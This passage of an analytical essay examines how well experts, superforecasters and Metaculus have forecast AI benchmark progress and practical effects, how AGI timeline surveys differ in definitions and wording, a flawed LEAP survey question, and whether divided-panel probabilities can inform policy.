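| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is an annual contest for secondary-school students, and AI systems reached gold-medal level there in July 2025. Treating each group's probability as a single forecast gives these Brier scores:

- for the superforecasters, (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955;
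- for the domain experts, (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835.

The experts scored 0.12 better than the superforecasters, but both groups did far worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. If AI had missed gold, the superforecasters would have scored about 0.0005 and the experts about 0.007, and hardly anybody would have noticed the superforecasters' lead.

The superforecasters gave low probabilities to all four results, so the evidence of poor calibration doesn't rest on a single question. If the four tests were independent, these forecasts would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance that AI would do this well on all of them, and the experts' forecasts would imply about 1 in 500. The real figures should be much less extreme, because a better model tends to improve on all four tests at once. Even so, the pattern looks more like a shared mistake about the pace of progress than bad luck on four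 separate questions.

The errors varied a good deal in size. For the three benchmarks, the percentages are presumably the chance forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the one achieved. If so, someone whose median forecast was exactly right would have given 50%, so the experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was barely an error.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that, across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a comparison sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was about the level of the tournament's 3rd percentile.

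The climate questions help to explain why the experts' lead on AI disappeared. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. In both fields the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The experts in the two fields were mostly different people, so this doesn't prove that the AI specialists were merely optimistic, but it is a reason not to treat their lead on four AI tests as proof of better judgment.

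The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, because forecasts that are too high often offset ones that are too low. Taking the median doesn't help much when nearly everyone is wrong in the same direction, as with the superforecasters' poor median forecast of 2.3% on the Olympiad question.

The panel did less well against two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the recent trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. FRI attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Skilled forecasters can add little on such questions, so the result reflects less badly on the panel, but anyone who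 pays for a panel should probably also compare its forecasts with a simple trend extrapolation.

FRI also checked whether participants who did well on the short-range questions held different views about the long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate participants had been much more or much less worried about AI than the rest, outsiders would have had some reason to trust one side, but neither side has so far proved to be better at forecasting.

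This finding is weaker evidence than it may seem. Thirty-eight questions, many about things that barely changed, give only a rough measure of anyone's skill, which tends to hide a correlation even if one exists. Few of the questions had much to do with what makes people worry about AI. Short-range accuracy may be unrelated to long-range judgment, or this test may have been too noisy to detect a relationship.

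### Forecasts of other benchmarks

A year before the tournament, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, began a series of contests in which forecasters predicted scores on MATH and other benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, with results falling in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". The superforecasters, whom Steinhardt had recruited through the company Hypermind, were the furthest off. Steinhardt himself and the combined forecast from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were the best calibrated. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

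*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the same contests to support the much broader claim that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade". It also reports that experts underpredicted progress by more than the other forecasters did. This is hard to reconcile with the ranking above, although both accounts show that forecasters underpredicted progress.

Trend extrapolation would not always have done better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, which led many people to expect that real progress would take years. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored about 76%, far above what a straight line through the earlier scores would have predicted.

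Metaculus reviewed its own resolved questions about AI and concluded that its combined forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. It rejects a critic's claim that its performance on yes-or-no questions was close to chance, arguing that this is true only for a small subset of its questions, or if one treats a Brier score of 0.207 as no better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. A forecaster who was 71% confident in every answer, and right 71% of the time, would score about the same as Metaculus. Such forecasts contain real information, though not a great deal, and both sides seem to overstate their case slightly.

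More recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI specialists, superforecasters and others. In late 2025, it asked for the best score that AI would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher. AI reached the experts' figure for 2030 about five years early.

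As a reader noted under FRI's article, this jump came on a set of only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but the gap was about three programming problems. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected much more, predicting at least 60% by 2030.

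LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon looked too cautious almost at once. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest task any AI could complete with 80% success was 1.5 hours, panelists predicted what that figure would be by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast and covered more than four-fifths of the rise experts had expected by December.

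The experts and superforecasters could still be right, since 3.1 hours is below both groups' medians. If they are wrong, their forecasts will almost certainly have been too low, because the longest recorded horizon can only go up unless METR revises its measurements.

A reporting bias makes experts look more pessimistic about AI progress than they are. When experts forecast the highest score by the end of a year, people can announce in May that a forecast was too low, but they have to wait until the year is over to say that one was too high. Forecasts of the year an event will happen have a similar problem. If AI wins gold at the Olympiad, the question resolves and the forecasters get poor scores. If it doesn't, the question usually stays open and nobody writes about it. A fair count has to include the predictions that expired without being reported.

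### Forecasts of AI's effects

Experts overestimated how much AI would speed up software developers in a randomised trial that METR published in 2025. In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Before the trial, economics experts predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, machine-learning experts predicted 38%, and the developers themselves predicted 24%. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

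METR has since qualified this result. In February 2026 it published early figures from a second trial, in which developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought they probably understated the benefit, because some developers withheld tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. AI may well save experienced developers time now, but the experts were forecasting the effect of early 2025 tools, and they predicted a speedup where the original trial found a slowdown.

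Forecasts can also overestimate AI's capabilities. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might become superhuman within a few years. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded its predictions for 2025. They found that the quantities they could measure, such as benchmark scores and company revenues, had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development that the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three. They were a small team, not a panel, and they expected faster progress than most experts do. They also published predictions specific enough to grade, which few people on any side of the argument have done.

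Since 2021, panels of experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. But Simon, Good and RAND's automation panel expected far too much of AI, and so did the specialists who predicted the results of METR's trial.

Gains on benchmarks may not carry over fully to practical work. Companies can score each attempt at a benchmark automatically and keep improving their models against it. A developer working on a large, familiar project already knows things about it that the AI does not, and she has to check what the AI produces. A forecaster could therefore predict the benchmark score accurately and still misjudge how much time she will save. RAND's experts had to predict machines and their effects on employment together, and they could have been wrong about employment even if the machines had arrived on time.

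The evidence about practical effects is much more limited, however. METR's trial tested one kind of worker with one generation of tools, while the benchmark forecasts cover several tests over several years. The XPT should eventually add more, because FRI plans to score questions in 2030 about labour force participation in rich countries and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

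## Whether panels agree on when advanced AI will arrive

Recent surveys put the arrival of AGI anywhere from 2028 to almost the end of the century, and some researchers say it is already here. Some of this disagreement is real, but the surveys also differ in their definitions of AGI, their respondents and the conditions they attach, and a small change of wording can move an estimate by decades.

### The newest estimates

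The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AGI in its spring 2026 survey. The research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth round in September 2026, although the researchers had answered in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports the results. Metaculus has an easier and a harder question about AGI, and listed a median date for each on 26 July 2026. The smallest survey is a poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, which Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) summarises.

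| Survey | Who answered | What has to happen | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | AI experts and superforecasters | More than half of LEAP's panelists agree that a commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, on condition that it happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
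| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042, if science continues undisrupted |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Same survey, different question | Every occupation can be automated | 2098, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, easier question, July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | One system passes a Turing test (judges cannot tell it from a person), resolves ambiguous sentences, does well on a school mathematics exam and learns a difficult video game | August 2028 |
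| Metaculus, harder question, July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | One system passes a longer Turing test, answers expert questions in many subjects, solves programming problems and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | A system performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for | Three to five years away |

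LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100, and 2050 as the date by which it is as likely as not if it does. Together, these answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The experts also gave 2039 and 2065 as the dates by which the conditional probability reaches 25% and 75%, so the overall probability is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% in about 2057, so reporting that the experts expect AGI by 2050 would put the date about seven years too early. This estimate is rough, because 80% and 2050 are medians of separate answers and few experts will have given exactly that pair.

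AI Impacts' dates have a different weakness, because none of the respondents had seen a model released in 2025 or 2026. The organisers emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, before removing people they had invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names.

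The answers to the recent Cybernews poll are hard to interpret. Of the 103 researchers, 23 (22.3%) said that AGI already exists, but only 20 said that current methods are sufficient to reach it. At least three of those who said AGI exists therefore did not say that current methods are sufficient. They may have had different things in mind when they answered the two questions.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at AI Futures forecast a narrower event, the arrival of an *Automated Coder*, so their dates do not belong in the table. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such an AI could arrive well before AGI as LEAP defines it, which covers law, accounting and every other mainly non-physical profession.

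### Comparing the definitions

The most obvious difference is whether physical work is included. LEAP excludes it, so an AI could count as AGI without being able to repair a boiler. AI Impacts asks about *high-level machine intelligence*, which has to accomplish every task, including physical ones. Metaculus's harder question includes a little physical work, the model car.

The definitions also allow different exceptions. LEAP's definition covers every non-physical occupation but lets AI fail at a tenth of the tasks in each. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) excludes only aspects of a task for which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. A single task that machines kept failing at would therefore delay the survey's high-level machine intelligence, but not LEAP's AGI.

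LEAP allows the system to cost up to five times as much as a human worker, whereas AI Impacts requires it to be cheaper. LEAP is stricter about availability, because its system has to be on the market, while AI Impacts asks respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption". If a company built a system that could do everything but kept it for its own use, the system could meet AI Impacts' definition but not LEAP's. LEAP also sets a higher standard of skill, since its AI has to beat the 90th percentile of professionals and not just "human workers".

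Even organisers can misstate these details. A footnote in the article announcing LEAP's results summarises the definition as outperforming "the top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. The top human is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile used in the actual definition, and "the vast majority" is vaguer than its 90% of the tasks in every occupation.

AI Impacts' respondents gave a date of 2042 and LEAP's experts gave 2050, even though AI Impacts' definition is stricter on physical work, breadth and cost. The AI Impacts respondents also answered about sixteen months earlier, before a period of rapid progress. For both reasons, one would expect AI Impacts to have the later date. LEAP's definition is stricter on skill and availability, which may explain some of the gap. The rest presumably comes from who took part and how the organisers asked the question.

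### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts' surveys show how much the wording of a question affects the answer. Researchers in the latest survey gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098, a gap of 56 years. In the previous round, the dates were 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69 years. Those earlier results appeared first in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and later in a journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart.

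The order of the dates is puzzling because a job, such as a surgeon's, consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see why they would need another half-century to be able to do surgery. A consistent forecaster should therefore expect all occupations to be fully automated no later than all tasks.

In this series, AI Impacts gives each respondent a random selection of the questions, so the two dates may come from different people. Individual researchers are therefore not necessarily contradicting themselves. But randomly chosen groups should hold similar views on average, which makes the effect of the wording harder to dismiss. According to Portfolio, the organisers do not know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of the sort of thing AI already does, and "every occupation" makes them think of the one job they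 cannot imagine a machine doing. They may also picture people losing their jobs, despite the instruction to think only about feasibility.

One response is to combine the answers to the two questions, as AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does for the 2023 data. It also shades in the middle half of the individual forecasts so that readers can see how far apart the respondents are. This is better than publishing only the earlier date, as summaries often do, but combining the answers assumes that both groups were estimating the same thing.

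The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 offers another comparison, because its forecasters dated several versions of advanced AI. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the superforecasters' medians:

- They expected a single system to pass a set of tests (a two-hour Turing test, expert questions, programming problems and a video game) by 2060.
- They gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would fully substitute for human labour or transform the world as profoundly.
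- They gave a 3.8% chance that "transformative AI" would exist by 2070, which meant that world output in some year would be at least 15% above any earlier year's.

The last two figures come from a post-tournament survey that had more respondents and offered no reward for accuracy. Even so, a journalist could use the same group's forecasts to write a headline supporting almost any view of AI, depending on which definition they picked.

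That survey also produced inconsistent forecasts. It asked for the probability that world output would make the same 15% jump by 2100, without calling the jump transformative AI. The median superforecaster said 3%, compared with 3.8% for 2070. The median fell from 16% to 10% among all experts and from 15% to 5% among AI specialists. An event cannot be less likely by 2100 than by 2070, so the medians could not have fallen if every respondent had been consistent. Many respondents must have been responding to the term "transformative AI" rather than its definition.

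### Who sits on LEAP

LEAP is meant to avoid several weaknesses of earlier surveys. It started in June 2025 and is due to question the same people every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers. The team found them through lists of highly cited authors, contributors to leading models, staff of policy institutes and similar groups, and through recommendations from people it had invited.

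These lists contained 4,013 names in the four main groups, and 280 of those people, about 7%, completed at least one survey. The industry group had the lowest share, at 57 out of 1,640. The organisers give more weight to answers from underrepresented kinds of people to make the panel resemble the original lists, and this left their main conclusions unchanged. Weighting cannot correct for differences the organisers cannot observe. For example, if engineers who expect AGI soon are too busy working on it to fill in surveys, the weighted results will still underrepresent their views.

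LEAP panelists see past figures for each quantity and usually give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecast, with their reasons. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. LEAP pays panelists partly for accuracy, so it needs rules for resolving every question. It will use a government statistic to resolve how much electricity AI uses. For broader questions, such as whether AGI exists, it asks panelists to forecast what the panel will say later.

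Resolving a question by vote is attractive because votes can be counted even when people don't agree on whether a system is AGI. It also created the worst problem in LEAP's first report.

### The three-scenario question

The first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outdoes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. On average, the experts answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. The report presented these figures as probabilities, as if the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

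Yarrow Bouchard criticised the question within days, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), and added further objections over the following weeks. One concerned the difference between a vote share and a probability. If a model predicts that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote, his predicted chance of winning may well be 90%, not 55%. Likewise, a panelist could be certain that progress will not be rapid and still expect 23% of her colleagues to say that it was.

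The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the consequences. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a probability *p*. If it happens, she expects a share *a* of the panel to say "rapid", and if it does not, she expects a share *b* to say so anyway. LEAP scored these answers by squared error, and under that rule her best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is:

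*s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

With *p* = 23%, *a* = 90% and *b* = 20%, she should answer about 36%. Solving the equation for *p* gives the belief behind a given answer, *p* = (*s* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). Three invented panelists who all answered 23% could hold very different views:

| Share saying "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share saying "rapid" if it is not | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
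|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 0% | 46% |

Only a panelist who trusts the panel completely has the belief that the report ascribed to everyone.

Few panelists are likely to have done this algebra during the survey. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what to predict. At least one superforecaster later said that he had misread it. Many others probably gave their own probability of rapid progress. If so, the original report was right about them by accident. Nobody can now tell which panelists answered this way, so the answers cannot be corrected.

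The institute accepted the point about the wording, and by early December 2025 it had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP's panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question itself, partly because forecasts of a vote can be scored, unlike a private opinion about "rapid progress". Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still make a useful prediction about his colleagues. As titotal replied, readers cannot tell from a single number whether such a panelist is describing AI or his colleagues. The suggested remedy was to ask for both a direct probability and a forecast of the vote, which would take panelists an extra minute or two and seems clearly worth it.

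Both sides agreed that the error affected one of the eighteen questions and that the report's main findings still held. But that question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, so it was among the most likely to be quoted.

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario assumes too much progress. It includes household robots that can unload a dishwasher and AI that can do roughly half of all freelance software jobs that take about eight hours. Respondents who expect less than this still have to choose it, and its position at the bottom of the scale may suggest to all respondents that it is the least they could reasonably expect. One of the report's authors replied that some people think AI has already reached the slow scenario. If so, respondents disagreed about the present as well as the future, and the question does not separate the two.

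LEAP's 2026 AGI question avoids the main error because it asks for a probability, though of a vote: that more than half the panelists will agree that AGI exists. The scoring argument is weaker here because the median date is 2050 and the panel is planned to run for at least three years, so it is far from certain that the panel will still exist to vote.

### Uncertainty within people and differences between them

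When a panel's forecasts are spread over many decades, the panelists may disagree with one another, or each of them may be unsure. Statisticians can separate the two using the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. If each panelist gives a probability distribution and the organisers average the distributions with equal weights, then

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between the persons' means.

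In a hypothetical example, Clara thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2050, and Emil thinks 2050 and 2070 are equally likely. Clara's mean is 2040 and Emil's is 2060. Each forecaster's two dates lie ten years from their mean, so the variance within each forecast is 10² = 100. The two means lie ten years from their midpoint, 2050, so the variance between forecasters is also 100. The pooled forecast gives a quarter of the probability to 2030, half to 2050 and a quarter to 2070. Its variance is ¼ × 20² + ½ × 0² + ¼ × 20² = 200, half from uncertainty within the forecasts and half from disagreement between the forecasters.

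The pooled forecast alone does not show this split. If Clara were certain of 2040 and Emil certain of 2060, pooling would give each date a 50% chance, and all the variance would come from their disagreement. If instead both thought 2040 and 2060 were equally likely, the pooled forecast would be the same, but they would not disagree at all. Debate might help in the first case, but in the second they could only look for better evidence.

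Across the questions in LEAP's first three surveys that let forecasters express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variance came from each forecaster's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between forecasters. If the forecasters resolved all their disagreements but each stayed as unsure as before, about half the variance would remain. The standard deviation, which measures spread in ordinary units such as years, is the square root of the variance, so it would fall by only about 30%.

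The figure is an average over questions on topics such as electricity use and benchmark scores, and the split for AGI dates could be quite different. It also relies on people's own estimates of their uncertainty, so overconfidence would make the within-person share look too small.

Experts can disagree widely. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Profession explains hardly any of this disagreement. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers made similar forecasts as groups, with few statistically significant differences. The industry respondents do not seem to share the outlook of the heads of the leading AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029.

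### Are the estimates converging?

LEAP's best evidence on this comes from a question it asked twice, in the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026. Panelists forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on the *Technological Richter Scale*, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (century), agriculture at level 9 (millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (epoch). In all, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times:

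| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Gap between them | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

The two groups' averages moved in the same direction and the gap between them roughly halved, but that doesn't necessarily mean individual participants came closer to agreeing. Over nine months in which all of them could follow the same news, about 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast of AI's importance, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

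The levels that people thought most likely provide better evidence of convergence. The share of experts who chose level 8 grew from 38% to 53%, and the most common choice among superforecasters changed from level 7 to level 8.

Superforecasters and experts have also moved closer on dates. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date for a system that passes the set of tests was 2060, fourteen years later than the experts' median of 2046. In LEAP's 2026 survey, the superforecasters' date was three years earlier than the experts'. The definitions differ, so the gaps between the groups can be compared but the dates themselves cannot.

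Other surveys show estimates moving earlier, but they don't show that people agree more. AI Impacts' estimate of when AI could do every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 at the end of 2024. Its respondents change from round to round, so some of the movement could reflect who answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a panel that keeps the same members can help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. The review describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates, but it also cites an older survey by Müller and Bostrom that put the 50% point at about the middle of the century, as LEAP's experts do now.

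The median forecast for the harder of Metaculus's two questions was 2040 in October 2022, according to Hadshar, and had moved up to 2032 by July 2026. The median for the easier one was 2028 on both dates. Forecasters evidently came to expect a much shorter gap between the two milestones.

The AI Futures forecasters' predictions have been less steady. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that tracks individual predictions, reports that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier in early 2026 in response to rapid progress at Anthropic. The group's August update moved the dates slightly earlier still. The gap with LEAP narrowed in 2025 and perhaps widened a few months later, so comparing the forecasts at only two points in time is weak evidence of whether the disagreement is being resolved.

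### What is agreed

Agreement is firmest on whether AGI will arrive this century. The median expert on LEAP gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, under a demanding definition, and the median superforecaster gave the same. The average expert also gave a 70% chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity by 2040, and the average superforecaster gave about 66%.

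These are still aggregates, and a panelist who gave AGI a 20% chance this century counts towards the median without agreeing with it.

Forecasters do not agree on when advanced AI will arrive. The panel's experts and superforecasters have similar medians, but Metaculus's forecasters expect a harder milestone about fifteen years earlier. Because the definitions differ, we cannot tell how much of that gap is real disagreement about the future. Researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. In the Cybernews poll, 52% said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough and 19% said that current methods are enough. A survey that asks only for a date will not capture that difference.

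## What the estimate of a divided panel can be used for

A government might ask ten experts how likely AGI is to arrive by the end of 2040, using a definition they all accept. If five say 10% and five say 70%, the median and the mean are both 40%, which none of them believes. An official then has to decide what, if anything, to do with the 40%.

### The case for ignoring the number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say that governments should disregard a related estimate, the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They start from the political principle that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models. A probability alone is not a justification, so the forecaster has to explain where it came from.

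An insurer can point to the accident records of similar drivers, who make up a *reference class*. Extinction by AI has no such class. People have suggested the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to judge whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it. They admit this is a matter of degree, since choosing a reference class always takes some judgment.

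A tested theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small ones, and they understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and how governments will respond to it.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, and judgments of this risk vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

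Narayanan and Kapoor argue that you cannot tell from a forecaster's good record on ordinary events whether she overestimates the probability of rare ones. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case she reports 1%, even for a one-in-a-million disaster. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than G.

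The figure of a trillion questions depends heavily on the assumption that F and G answer different questions, which lets luck outweigh the tiny difference in their skill. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and a rough calculation gives about 80,000. Only about 800 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, where F and G differ, so 800 questions about rare events would be enough. It is harder to find 800 rare events that resemble extinction by AI closely enough for the test to be informative, which is the reference class problem again.

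Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use these estimates to justify restricting AI development, and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events, but say that these particular ones lack support. Some sceptics go further and claim that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records this claim.

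A reader commenting on their essay points out that the two also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. It is hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk well enough to justify restrictions.

### Which premises apply to timelines

Timeline forecasts mostly avoid the problem of rare events, because 10% and 70% are not tiny probabilities. Whatever happens by the end of 2040, the two groups' Brier scores will differ widely, although one event is not enough to show which group forecasts better. Questions about earlier milestones will also resolve, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who predicts some milestones well will probably predict others well.

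Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, was less hopeful. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), he called it "completely wishful thinking" to expect two-year questions to settle the long-range dispute. His team had compared the third of the tournament's participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried. The two groups' median short-range forecasts hardly differed, so the outcomes could do little to show which group was right. As Karger had expected, the Institute later found no link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about extinction. Short-range accuracy might still be linked to forecasts of AI arrival dates, because these have more in common with benchmark questions than forecasts of extinction do.

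Forecasts of AGI also lack a tested theory. As an example of a weak theory, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the way some researchers estimate the computing power AGI will need, which is to assume that it must perform about as many computations as a human brain. The lack of a reference class is only partly a problem here, because benchmark scores and computing budgets have histories that a forecaster can extrapolate. But no earlier case shows how far along those trends AGI lies.

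People may also disagree about whether a forecast AI milestone has been reached, a problem that forecasts of extinction don't have. When Narayanan and Kapoor were writing, more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought this definition was too weak to matter much for policy.

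Their political premise is weaker for less burdensome policies. They accept less rigorous forecasts for preparing for economic disruption. So by their standards, the ten experts' answers could not justify a ban on training large models, but they could help a government decide how much to spend on retraining workers if the experts also explained their reasoning.

### Why state probabilities at all

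Officials rely on forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. Karger points out that people in congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is large enough to discuss but rarely say what probability they are starting from. Vague words cause the same trouble as METR's "plausible" did. Karger's interviewer notes that a "high" risk from AI could mean 2% or 80%.

The tournament's organisers spent about six months on definitions before asking for numbers, which then helped them locate the disagreement. Experts and superforecasters both gave about a 0.004% chance of extinction by natural causes such as an asteroid, so the experts were not simply more alarmed about everything. The groups differed moderately on AI's abilities. Experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. They differed much more on the consequences. In the tournament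 itself, AI experts gave a 25% chance that annual world economic growth would exceed 15% before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

People can also use numbers to show how they expect to change their minds. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, describes two hypothetical people, one who puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million and one who puts it at 10%. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, the first would raise their estimate to one in a thousand, and the second only to 10.2%, having already expected such an attack.

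The example contains a mistake. The first person gives the attack a 1% chance, and 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times her total estimate. Readers can find this mistake only because the example uses numbers. If she had said "very unlikely" and then "rather more worried", nobody could have shown that her views were inconsistent.

The numbers may still be inaccurate. Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies somewhere between the groups, and the right probability for the invented panel's question could be 3% or 90%. He also concedes that policymakers find it hard to rely on a number without an explanation, and Narayanan and Kapoor praise the tournament for publishing the participants' reasons. They disagree with Karger less than it first appears, because he defends the forecasts mainly as a record of what people believe, while they object mainly to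 using them to justify policy.

### Belief and plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests adding two measures from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical method for reasoning with incomplete evidence.

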